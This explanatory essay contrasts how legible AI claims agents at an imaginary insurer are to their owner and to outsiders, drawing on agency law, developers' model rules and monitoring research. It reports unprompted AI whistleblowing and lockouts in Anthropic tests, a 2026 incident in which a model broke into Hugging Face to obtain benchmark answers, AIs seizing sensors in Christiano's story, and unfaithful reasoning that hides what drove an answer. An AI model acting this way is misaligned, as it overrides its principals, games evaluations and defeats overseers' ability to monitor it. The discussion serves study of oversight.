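# Legibility to an AI system's owner versus legibility to outsiders

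## What does it mean to understand an AI system, and who needs to?

An AI system is legible to an audience to the extent that the audience can find out what the system does and why, and check the answer. The company that runs a system can usually see much more than regulators, courts, journalists, researchers and the people affected by the system's decisions. Much technical work on AI safety aims at an AI that does what the people in charge of it want and gives them a true account of its work. Success in that work may do little for anyone outside the company. This difference in legibility matters most where a private firm uses AI to decide things about people who have no say in how the firm runs.

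An imaginary car insurer has handed its claims to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents read the accident report, examine the photographs, set a payment and send it. A director notices that payouts on rear-end collisions have fallen and asks the agents why. Within a minute, they accurately explain that they had started to estimate the force of each impact from photographs of the bumper, and that below a certain force they now treat a neck injury as unlikely and pay less for it. The director can then ask for the threshold, or for twenty sample files from either side of it.

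Other people have an interest in the same change. A claimant with a sore neck gets a one-line letter stating an amount. The insurance regulator gets an annual filing that shows the change, if at all, as a slightly lower total. A journalist who has heard from several unhappy drivers calls the press office and gets a statement about fair and prompt service.

The details of the imaginary case are plausible. Green (2026) reports in *A $1,200 claim took eight months* that claims systems can now use photographs of vehicle damage to estimate impact force and the likelihood of injury, provided that the teams handling injury claims can access the photographs. Jergler (2026) reports in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* that some customers surveyed by the research firm J.D. Power feel the photos they submit through a claims app go unused or unseen. In the imaginary case, the photo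 decided the claim, but the claimant cannot tell that it did.

### Owners, developers and outsiders

In this example, the owner of an AI system is the company or person whose instructions the system serves, so the insurer owns its claims agents. Lawyers and economists call the party an agent acts for the principal, and an AI system's principal is usually its owner. Outsiders are everyone who has a stake in the system but does not direct it.

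An AI system's owner may or may not have built it. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the American insurer Allstate has its own language-model system, ALLIE, and plans to launch a personal assistant for customers on top of it early in 2027. Allstate is largely both the owner and the developer. Other insurers buy their systems from companies such as CLARA Analytics, which sells what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). An insurer that signs up is the owner, CLARA is the developer, and another firm may have trained the underlying model. An owner can therefore lack information about its own system. For example, many current models write a chain of thought, which is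 reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. A developer may see the raw, unedited text, while the insurer sees a summary or nothing.

The agents in the example are also trying to do what their owner wants, a property that researchers call intent alignment. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, as long as it believed that the person liked apples. Aligned claims agents could likewise give the director a wrong answer, so the accuracy of their answer is a further assumption of the example.

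Christiano's definition involves two parties, and the claimant is neither of them. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), where Christiano uses the name "intent alignment", he shifts within a few sentences from an AI that does what "you" want to one that does what "we" want, and the usual example of failure is an AI whose aims conflict with humanity's. The choice of pronoun hardly matters for one person with one assistant, or for humanity facing a rogue machine. It does matter for an insurer, because the company and the claimant want different things and the agents work for the company.

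This does not make the agents hostile to claimants. They would try to help customers understand their payments, but only if the insurer wanted that. Disclosure, which means giving outsiders information about a system, is a separate act by the owner, so an AI that explains itself well to a director has not disclosed anything by doing so.

### Interpretable to whom?

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same ambiguity some years ago with the word "interpretable". Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that nobody should ask whether a system is interpretable without naming the audience. They kept apart an explanation, which is information a system provides about the cause of its output, and an interpretation, which is the understanding somebody gains from it. The same explanation can leave one reader well informed and another none the wiser. They then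 set out six roles that people can hold around a system, and illustrated them with, among other things, a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications:

- Creators build the system. The paper divides them into implementers, who do the work, and "owners", who hold the intellectual property. That is a different use of "owner" from the one above: CLARA would qualify, and its insurance customers would not.
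- Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs. At the bank these are the staff who deal with customers.
- Executors make the decisions that the outputs inform. At the bank they are more senior employees, and at the insurer the director is one.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decision affects, such as the loan applicant or the claimant.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into the training, for instance earlier borrowers. They may not know that it did.
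- Examiners audit or investigate the system. A financial regulator or an ombudsman can be one, and so can a defendant's lawyers on appeal.

One person can hold several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject, so nobody has to ask whose understanding counts. The insurer's agents, by contrast, have taken over the operators' work and much of the executors', as Tomsett and colleagues thought machines might increasingly do, and almost everyone else is an outsider. The journalist doesn't fit neatly into any of the six roles, because journalists investigate as examiners do but lack an examiner's right of access.

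People in different roles want different things from an explanation. An executor wants to decide well, while a decision-subject wants to know why a decision was made, often in order to contest it or to do better next time. These aims can conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the risk score will game it, and the insurer could reasonably fear the same of drivers who learn the force threshold.

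Examiners have the most demanding needs. To investigate an old decision, they need a system that stored its explanation at the time or can reproduce it exactly, and Tomsett and colleagues warn that this could be very costly for a system that keeps changing as it learns. In two of their examples, the data-protection authority usually becomes an examiner only after a complaint or a request for information. A claimant who doesn't know that a force threshold exists is unlikely to complain about it. According to the paper, creator-owners ultimately settle these conflicts by deciding how explainable and transparent to make their systems for each role. When an insurer buys its agents from a vendor, the two firms share that power.

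The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person. In the version that Zednik (2019) adopts in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, a system is opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that X could cite to explain what the system did. A claim that a system is opaque is therefore incomplete unless it says to whom. The claims system became less opaque to the director in the minute after the question but stayed just as opaque to the claimant, because the definition does not tie one person's knowledge to another's.

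The relevant elements also differ from person to person. In Zednik's bank example, a teller needs to know what sort of entry goes into the income and address fields and which output is the risk score, while an engineer needs to know the internal variables that connect those inputs to the score. The claimant with the sore neck would get nothing from a table of a neural network's parameters, but a sentence stating the threshold would be enough.

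### What stands in the way

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in the algorithms that filter spam, flag card fraud and score credit. Companies and states deliberately keep some details secret. Many people lack the technical skill to understand an algorithm even when they can see it. Machine-learning models are hard even for experts to follow because of how they work and the scale at which they run.

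A faithful AI helps its owner cope with a lack of technical skill and, up to a point, with the system's complexity. The director does not need to read code, because the agents answer in plain English and will rephrase on request. No person could read a hundred thousand claim files to find out what had changed, but the agents can. They can also run old claims through the new procedure and list the payments that come out differently. It is harder to decide how far the director should trust an AI's account of its own inner workings, but a director who can ask questions and probe the answers is better placed than one who can only read a printout.

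The insurer keeps its threshold secret from claimants because it fears gaming, competitors or a bad headline, and agents that do what the insurer wants will keep it secret too. Outsiders can also use AI. A claimant can paste the letter into a chatbot, which will make up for the claimant's lack of skill as well as the director's agents make up for the director's, but a one-line letter contains very little information for it to use.

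The prospects are better where both sides can look at the same thing. Jergler quotes Joe Ledbetter, a senior developer at the claims app Encircle, who says that contractors' and payers' damage estimates are closer together now that both sides use AI than they were when humans produced them. Ledbetter's firm produces roughly a thousand AI-written scopes of work a day, so his claim deserves some skepticism. It is still plausible, because either party can photograph a soaked wall, whereas only the insurer has its rule for what a sore neck is worth.

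### Access, interpretation and verification

To understand an AI system, an audience needs access to the relevant records, the ability to interpret them, and a way to verify that they are true and complete. Burrell's list covers obstacles to the first two. Secrecy blocks access, while complexity and a lack of skill hinder interpretation. The list has no obvious counterpart for verification.

A credit example in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, shows why verification has to be on the list. A bank tells a rejected applicant that the application would have been approved with an income above $3,000, ten more years in the job and a loan $100,000 smaller. This is true, but the model would also have approved the same applicant as a man, and the bank deliberately leaves that out. One decision can have several correct explanations, so whoever chooses among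 them can mislead without saying anything false. The applicant understands the explanation but lacks someone who can run the model again with one field changed. That person might be a court's expert or a regulator's auditor. At an AI company, it might be an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the firm with some of the access that staff have.

For the four people in the insurer example, the conditions come out roughly like this:

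| | Access | Interpretation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Every claim file and the agents' logs | Asks the agents, and asks again | Can pull files, rerun claims or order an audit |
| Claimant | A one-line letter and the photos they sent in | Sees the amount but no rule behind it | Hardly any, short of a complaint or a lawsuit |
| Regulator | An annual filing, and more on request | Has expert staff, but totals hide the cause | Can examine the insurer if something prompts it |
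| Journalist | A press statement and public filings | Depends on the insurers' own categories | Can compare the statement with claimants' stories |

The journalist's row has a real parallel. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from its analysis of insurers' regulatory filings, that car insurers had paid nothing on 45% of the auto liability and medical claims they closed the year before. An earlier *Journal* report put the share at 44% of resolved claims for the five largest home insurers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to some of the biggest companies for data. Hemenway (2026) recounts the industry's answer in *Industry Reacts to Senators' Letter for Claims Data and Recent Reports*. The industry said that a closed claim is not the same as a denied one, because many claims fall below the deductible and others include flood losses that the policy probably does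 not cover.

The dispute is about claims totals, not AI, which makes it a fairly clean example of having access to information without being able to interpret it. The reporters had the filings, but as outsiders they could not sort the unpaid claims by reason, and readers could not check either side's account.

The insurers, as a group, were not much better prepared. David Bell, board chair of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, told its annual meeting that the industry needed clear facts to answer such headlines. Hemenway's *APCIA Says Claims Data Standards in Works to Better Combat Criticism* (2026) reports that the industry could not respond quickly because it has no consistent definitions or standard coding for how claims end. The association is now drafting a common template. So it isn't safe to assume that owners always know their own business. But an insurer with agents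 like the ones in the example could probably sort its own closed claims by reason in an afternoon, though the senators would still have to ask for the result.

### Why the difference matters

A society in which most institutions run this way is a larger worry than one insurer's neck-injury payments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling.

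Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, which gives even unwilling rulers and firms a reason to keep people fed, educated and more or less content. As AI takes over the work, that need fades, and deliberate steering weakens along with it. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. The harm then spreads between the economy and politics, since economic power buys political influence and policy reshapes the economy. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe. They write that this drift can occur even while every individual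 AI successfully follows its own local instructions.

Legibility to outsiders matters most directly for the deliberate steering. Drivers can leave a stingy insurer only if they can tell which insurers are stingy. *Aggregator bosses plead for access to standardised claims data* (McGee, 2026) reports that the chief executives of three British price-comparison sites, Compare the Market, Money Supermarket and Confused, have asked the government to help them standardise data on insurers' claims performance. If comparison sites need help with this, a driver at renewal time has little chance of working it out. Drivers would still lack this information even if an insurer's claims system were intent-aligned and its owner understood it well.

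*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms more than from measurements, and it concedes that many of the systems it discusses have no external reference point against which to measure their alignment. Several steps in the argument are open to doubt. AI may not displace people from nearly all work, and governments or markets may correct course along the way. The paper replies that each of these systems can drag the others down, but this is a possibility rather than a forecast. The gap between the director and the claimant rests on much weaker assumptions, namely that a company knows why it pays what it pays and has some reason to keep that to itself.

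## What does a faithful AI owe its owner, and what may it tell others?

A human claims manager who explained the force threshold to the director and kept it from claimants would be doing nothing unusual. The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, expects roughly that. Courts developed its rules for stockbrokers, estate agents and company officers long before software agents existed. Under those rules, an agent has to disclose a good deal to the principal and much less to other people.

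### What agency law asks of an agent

The standard American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which judges often follow although no legislature passed it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contain most of the text that matters here, and DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains the rest. Deborah DeMott oversaw the drafting as the Restatement's official Reporter. An agent's duties include:

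- Loyalty (§8.01). The agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship.
- Confidentiality (§8.05). The agent must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party".
- Information (§8.11). The agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties.

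Together these duties create a gap between what the director and the claimant can learn, even if no one misbehaves. The threshold is material to the work, so a human in the agents' place would have to tell the director about it. It is also the insurer's confidential information, so the same person could not disclose it to a claimant for the claimant's benefit. The insurer can lift that restriction, but the claimant can't, because §8.06 excuses most disloyal conduct if the principal has given informed consent.

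An agent's duty of loyalty can require it to keep quiet even about public facts. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, recounts an English case, Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood, in which one firm of solicitors acted for both sides of a property sale. The firm knew that the buyer had recently come out of prison for fraud, and it had lent the buyer the whole deposit, but it told the seller neither fact. Although the conviction was on the public record, telling the seller about it would have breached the firm's duty to the buyer. The firm therefore owed its two clients incompatible duties. A company that used one AI system both to value claims and to advise claimants would be in much the same position.

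The duty to inform does not apply when telling the principal would violate a superior duty to someone else, or when the principal has said it does not want that kind of information. DeMott points out that company directors can make little use of the second exception, because their own duties to the company restrict how far they may shield themselves from what senior officers know. DeMott's example is a chief executive of Yahoo, who may have broken the duty to inform by not telling the board about material changes to a deputy's pay package.

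The duty of confidentiality also has exceptions. The Restatement's commentary on §8.05 allows an agent to reveal confidential information to protect a superior interest of the agent or a third party, for instance by telling the authorities that the principal is committing a crime. Ventry (2017) notes that even lawyers, whose duty of secrecy is unusually strict, have always had discretion to disclose confidences to prevent certain crimes or frauds by a client. But these exceptions only permit disclosure, so an agent who may reveal a fraud may usually also keep quiet about it, and the claimant gets no right to hear of it.

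Who the principal is also matters. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, discusses Cindy Ossias, a lawyer at California's insurance department who gave confidential documents to legislative investigators. The disclosure hurt the commissioner who ran the department, but Simon argues that it did not necessarily hurt the client, and that a commissioner with such a large conflict of interest may have had no authority to decide the question for the client. The insurer's agents likewise work for the company, not the director, so they could take a worrying instruction to the compliance office or the board without being disloyal to their principal.

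The law also helps outsiders by treating a principal as knowing the facts its agent has learned, where those facts are material to the agent's duties. An insurer could not defend itself by saying that only the claims manager knew about the threshold. This rule is useful to a claimant who is already in court and can show what the manager knew, but much less useful to one who has only a one-line letter.

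### Can the duties transfer to software?

None of this binds the insurer's AI agents directly. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, notes that an AI system cannot currently take on fiduciary duties, the duties of someone entrusted with another person's affairs. Nor can anyone sue it for breach of contract or prosecute it. Legal scholars therefore mostly offer agency law as a guide to how developers should build agents. They agree on a fair amount about how an agent should treat its owner, but differ more about how it should treat everyone else.

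Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, borrows heavily from the traditional duties. An AI agent would have to tell its user about facts that might create a conflict of interest, and a duty of confidentiality would forbid it from disclosing information against the user's interests. Kolt sees a difficulty with the duty to inform, because it covers what an agent knows or should know. Researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model knows or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. Kolt also notes that the law expects an agent to deal honestly with third parties as well as with the principal, and argues that society at large is vulnerable to what agents do.

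Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, criticize computer scientists for focusing on the agent and its programmer or user while neglecting the third party on the other side of a deal. They also distinguish loyalty from alignment in general. A shopping agent might find the same item at $425 and $450 and buy the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with the seller. The user would never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

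Riedl and Desai want third parties to learn the principal's identity, so that they can decide whether to do business with that principal and know who is liable. This would not help the claimant, who already knows the insurer's name. Desai and Riedl's later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), rejects applying agency law directly to software and instead treats it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. It recommends that agents explain their actions, but the explanations are for users, who can then correct or prevent mistakes.

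Boeglin is the most explicit about how an agent's loyalty to its principal can disadvantage other people. Where the principal's aims conflict with society's, the agent must put the principal's first, though it need not do anything criminal, tortious or contrary to public policy. One of Boeglin's examples is a chatbot that began offering to haggle over prices on the website of the makeup brand Iconic London in late 2023. The bot works mainly for the brand, and it owes the shopper only what one party to a possible contract owes the other. But Boeglin adds that some relationships, such as those with lawyers, doctors and investment advisers, affect the public interest so routinely that they warrant special rules. Insurance claims seem good candidates for similar rules if AI handles most of them.

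O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to their principals but refuse to take illegal actions for them. Boeglin calls this perhaps the most "full-throated" defense so far of making legal rules central to AI safety. But refusal protects outsiders from some harms without informing them of anything. If an agent refuses to forge a medical report, the claimant is spared the forgery but doesn't find out that anyone asked for one.

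Engineering targets can have the same lopsidedness. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain on behalf of individual people. It turns five agency duties (loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence) into events that a program can check in a log. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the correct outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The benchmark reports candor separately. It defines candor as making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, but the rate it reports is for misreporting an offer to the principal. An agent could therefore deceive the other side and still count as faithful if it got the right deal and kept its principal's secrets. That is defensible in a test about individuals who face large institutions. It is less so if an insurer trains its claims agents on the same score, because those agents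 could deceive claimants and still score well.

### Lying, declining to answer and not volunteering

Suppose the claimant with the sore neck asks whether a photograph affected the payment. The agents could say no, which would be a lie. They could say that they can't discuss how the insurer values injuries, which would at least let the claimant know there is something to ask about. If the claimant had never asked, the agents could have left the photograph unmentioned.

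Whether silence deceives someone depends on what that person is entitled to expect. DeMott (2015), in *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace*, explains that a fiduciary can deceive by omission, because the other person trusts the fiduciary to be forthcoming. The director relies on the agents to raise problems and could fairly feel deceived if they didn't mention the threshold, but the claimant has no such relationship with them.

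Deception doesn't need a false statement either, as the bank's selective explanation to its rejected loan applicant showed. DeMott borrows an example from the philosopher Collin O'Neil, in which Bob spills coffee on Sue's laptop, then dips her cat's paws in cold coffee so that Sue will blame the cat. DeMott thinks this may count as misrepresentation under ordinary fraud law, which requires no special relationship of trust. The insurer could similarly send a letter that dwells on a gap in the claimant's medical treatment, hoping the claimant will think the gap is the reason for the low payment.

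The published rules of two leading developers set similar limits on what their models may conceal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It counts selective framing and technically true statements as deception when they are meant to create a false impression. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, may still give Claude another name and persona, put topics off limits and have it keep the operator's instructions confidential. Claude may then refuse to reveal those instructions, but it may not claim to have none, and it may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

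OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also lets businesses keep their instructions private and tells the model to decline to answer rather than lie about them. Its default on withholding information is stricter than Anthropic's. It counts deliberately leaving out information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying, although it allows for confidential instructions. By default, Anthropic has Claude share relevant information, but an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh that.

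A model must volunteer only a few things regardless of what the operator wants. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI's rules ask the model to offer safety advice when a conversation reveals an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These rules don't require a model to tell someone that their neck claim was underpaid.

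Many of these protections also belong to users, the people talking to the model. A claimant who uses a chat window on the insurer's website is a user and could at least learn that the assistant won't discuss valuations, but one whose file passes through back-office agents never talks to a model. Anthropic's constitution gives such people some protection, since it instructs Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. That should rule out the misleading letter about medical treatment, but probably not the one-line letter.

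### Should an AI ever report its owner?

In tests, some AI models that came across fraud have gone further and told the authorities without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model in May 2025, describes a scenario in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified clinical-trial data. The model had access to email and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly on its values, and it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration. In other tests that combined serious wrongdoing, powerful tools and a prompt to take initiative, it also locked users out of systems or emailed journalists.

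Those striking examples are little evidence of how often such things happen. Anthropic ran a wider test of 14 leading models on 111 starting scenarios, using Petri, a tool it released in October 2025. In Petri, one AI acts out a scenario with the model under test and another AI grades the transcript. Anthropic also looked at reporting, and found that how likely a model was to report misconduct depended on how much freedom it had, how severe the misconduct was and whether the fictional company's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario had made explicitly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that these models might be following a familiar story pattern more than trying to reduce harm.

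*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents contact outside parties without the user's instruction or knowledge when the material for their task contains planted evidence of misconduct. The rates varied widely between model families. Instructions that nudged agents to act morally raised the rates substantially. More complex tasks lowered them, as did additional tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agents other obvious things to do. Claims agents have complex tasks, many tools and a fixed procedure, so they would probably report rarely. An insurer could make reporting even rarer through ordinary product design, without telling the agents to keep quiet.

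Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently wants its models to report misconduct to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic's constitution accepts that reporting severe misconduct could in principle be right once a model has exhausted the alternatives. But for now it tells Claude to basically rule this out, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to respond to danger within the conversation and not to intervene outside it unless instructed. Both companies sell to businesses that would be reluctant to buy a model that might report them, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits.

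The best argument for reporting is that AI removes an informal check on fraud. A large fraud used to need the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might refuse or talk. An AI that keeps every confidence can do the same work without that risk to the owner. The law also lets a human agent reveal a principal's crime, so a flat ban on reporting would hold an AI to stricter secrecy than a human. Anthropic concedes something like this when it says its rule can depart from what an exemplary professional would do.

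False accusations are the most obvious problem. If an insurer's AI agents handled a million files a year and wrongly reported fraud in one in a thousand, the authorities would get a thousand false reports a year from that company alone. The agents often have only some of the relevant facts, and a competitor or an angry customer could plant documents to trigger a report.

Owners would also change their behavior. A director who thought the agents might call the police would stop telling them things, or buy a model that doesn't report anyone. The company would then understand its own work less well, and outsiders might gain nothing. An AI that reports also has no legal standing of its own. It can't swear to a statement or take responsibility for a malicious accusation, so investigators would have to find a person or a document to support its claims.

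At present, the case against letting a model send reports to outsiders on its own initiative looks stronger than the case for it. Models that raise the alarm about sugar in candy should not decide when to contact the authorities. But most of these objections concern unprompted accusations to outsiders. They are much weaker against an AI that takes its concerns to the company's board, refuses to take part, or answers a regulator's questions truthfully.

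That last possibility amounts to a duty of candor to regulators, which has precedents. Oregon Realtors, an association of estate agents, warns that an agent's statutory duties to be honest and to disclose hidden material defects override the duties to obey the client and keep confidences. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to be open and cooperative, and to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. An equivalent duty for AI would require a company's systems to answer an authorized regulator truthfully and completely, even if the owner would rather they didn't. The company could see the questions and answers, so it could correct mistakes and object where a document is legally privileged. The AI would not accuse anyone on its own initiative, so this duty would not produce the thousand bad reports.

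### The insurer under three rules

Suppose the claims agents also discover that one in five claimants who were paid less because of the force threshold later sent in medical records showing a real neck injury. The agents tell the director, who leaves the threshold unchanged because the savings are large.

Under pure loyalty, the agents have told the director what they know and now help to carry out the decision. They keep sending letters that state only an amount. If a claimant asks about the photographs, the agents give whatever answer serves the insurer best. If the regulator asks, they help the director find the reply that reveals the least, even a false one if the director is willing to take the risk. Agency law does not require this of human agents, because their duty to obey under §8.09 covers only lawful instructions. But an AI that tries to do what its owner wants and has no other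 constraint would behave this way.

Under loyalty within the law, the agents refuse to lie to the regulator or alter a file. Any other changes depend on state law. Under the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model law on unfair claims practices, insurers should give a prompt, reasonable and accurate explanation when they deny a claim or offer a compromise settlement. In a state with such a law, the agents might object to the one-line letter and insist on mentioning the low-force impact. The insurer's lawyers could reply that the payment was a full valuation and not a compromise, and the agents would then have to decide whose reading of the law to follow. Either way, the one-in-five figure would probably stay inside the company, because a letter about one person's claim need not include the error rate across all claims.

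If the agents have a duty to answer regulators truthfully, a regulator can get that figure by asking for it. An examiner might ask whether the company has changed how it values neck injuries and what evidence it has that the new method works. The agents would have to disclose the threshold, the date it took effect and the share of low-paid claimants who turned out to be hurt. The examiner would then know about as much as the director does on this one subject.

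The examiner has to think of the question first, though, and a slightly lower total in an annual filing doesn't prompt it. A standing request would help, such as one for every change in valuation rules that cut average payments by more than 2%, which the agents could answer in minutes. The claimant still learns nothing unless the regulator acts or publishes its findings. The agents can also reveal only what they know. If the director had hired a consultant to set the threshold and given the agents only a table of payments, they could answer every question truthfully and the examiner would still not learn why the payments fell.

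## How well does the owner really understand?

In the insurance example, the director got an accurate answer within a minute, which was an optimistic assumption. Even a faithful AI can explain only what it knows about its own work, and only to someone who thinks to ask and has time to listen.

### What the owner gains

With forty human adjusters, no one person would have known the full reason for a fall in payments. Some adjusters would have grown stricter on purpose, and a few without realizing it. The director could have ordered a review, but reading a hundred thousand files at fifteen minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than a dozen people working for a year. The reviewers would instead have read a few hundred files and reported the next quarter.

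AI agents let owners ask about a system with very little effort. They can also fit the answer to whoever asks: the director wants to know the effect on costs, while the company's lawyer wants to know whether the threshold treats some groups of claimants worse than others. Follow-up questions may matter most, because they can expose a misreading of a written report that might otherwise last for months. If the director asks "so we pay nothing below the threshold?", the agent can correct the mistake immediately.

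If nothing else changed, a company with such agents would almost certainly know more about its claims than it did before. But automation also changes what the company has to understand, because the agents can use rules too complex for a human adjuster to remember.

### What an honest answer leaves out

Suppose the agents report that the average payment for neck injuries in rear-end collisions has fallen by 6%. That could be true if payments fell by 30% for the one claimant in seven who photographed the car in the dark, and by 2% for everyone else. An honest summary might not mention this difference. The agents could also split the claims by the age of the car, the state or the repair shop, and they have to guess which splits the director would care about. They can guess wrong and still be aligned in Christiano's sense.

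The director also asked only because payouts had fallen. If another change had raised payments for back injuries by the same amount, the total would have stayed flat and the director would not have asked. It would help if agents volunteered important facts, as agency law expects of human agents. But agents that adjust hundreds of small rules a week need a standard for what is important. Reporting too many changes would produce a digest that nobody reads, but a standard strict enough to keep it short may exclude the force threshold.

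This problem of volume already exists at AI companies. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. One researcher concluded from an analysis of the incident that agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without more AI (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one AI agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. So owners increasingly rely on some agents to understand what others are doing.

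### Who in the company understands?

A company's understanding of its AI system is divided among its people. At the insurer, an engineer may know that the image model underestimates impacts in poor light, but not that payments depend on its estimates. The claims director knows the threshold for payment. The finance chief knows that the average claim costs less, the board has seen one slide about it, and the shareholders see a ratio of claims to premiums. Nobody has connected what the engineer knows with what the claims director knows, even though no one has lied.

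AI could fix some of this. The agents work for the company, so a board member could in principle question them directly and get the same answer the director got. But the board member would need access, and a chief executive may not want the board to question the claims system. A company's board can therefore remain uninformed even if the agents are aligned and perfectly candid.

Christiano explored a more extreme version in a 2021 short story. Machines gradually take over factories, finance and defence. Human chief executives still decide what to delegate, but they can sound as if they understand the business only because AI assistants supply their talking points. People can no longer follow the factory designs or the arguments for investments, so they judge by results, such as whether the money arrives and the products sell. They can see and fix the early failures, such as when an AI adviser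 puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colludes with its auditors to produce a flattering quarterly report. Engineers respond with better training, more sensors and audits of the auditors. Eventually people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI.

The AI systems in the story are not faithful in the sense used here, so the story gives little evidence about how a faithful AI would behave. Training has taught them to make things look good to people, even people with excellent instruments, and in the end they seize the sensors so that no bad news can appear. Christiano also did not offer the story as his main forecast. He set it in a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expected and society handles AI more competently than he expected.

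However, even an honest AI could leave a chief executive with only talking points. The executive could recite true ones and still be unable to tell them from false ones. If the AI is faithful, an executive who asked follow-up questions could learn more. A company could test whether its executives understand the claims system by showing them ten new claims and asking them to predict the payments before seeing the actual amounts. Someone who only has talking points would do badly on this test.

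Developers also have trouble understanding their models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that every leading AI lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Part of that work is interpretability research, which examines a model's internals rather than its behavior. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. If the firms that build the models struggle to understand them, an insurer that rents one is unlikely to understand it fully.

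### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

The agents' explanation to the director could also be sincere but wrong, because a model may not know why it did something. The insurer could check the model's chain of thought, if it has access. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Monitorability is a looser standard: how well an observer can detect something specific, such as an intention to cause harm. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors from its reasoning.

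A common test of faithfulness slips a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the experimenters check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1–20% of cases. The force threshold resembles such a hint, because an agent could base a payment decision on the bumper photograph and write only about the medical records.

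Reading the reasoning is still much better than not reading it. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) found that it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, one agent acknowledged in reasoning quoted by Axios that the attack was outside the intended scope, then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. A log of actions would not have shown as plainly that the agent knew the attack was out of scope. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and others, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile.

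*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can tell which steps of a model's reasoning matter. The researchers cut off a small open model's solution to a maths problem after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from there. They counted a step as consequential if adding it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks look equally important to a reader. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

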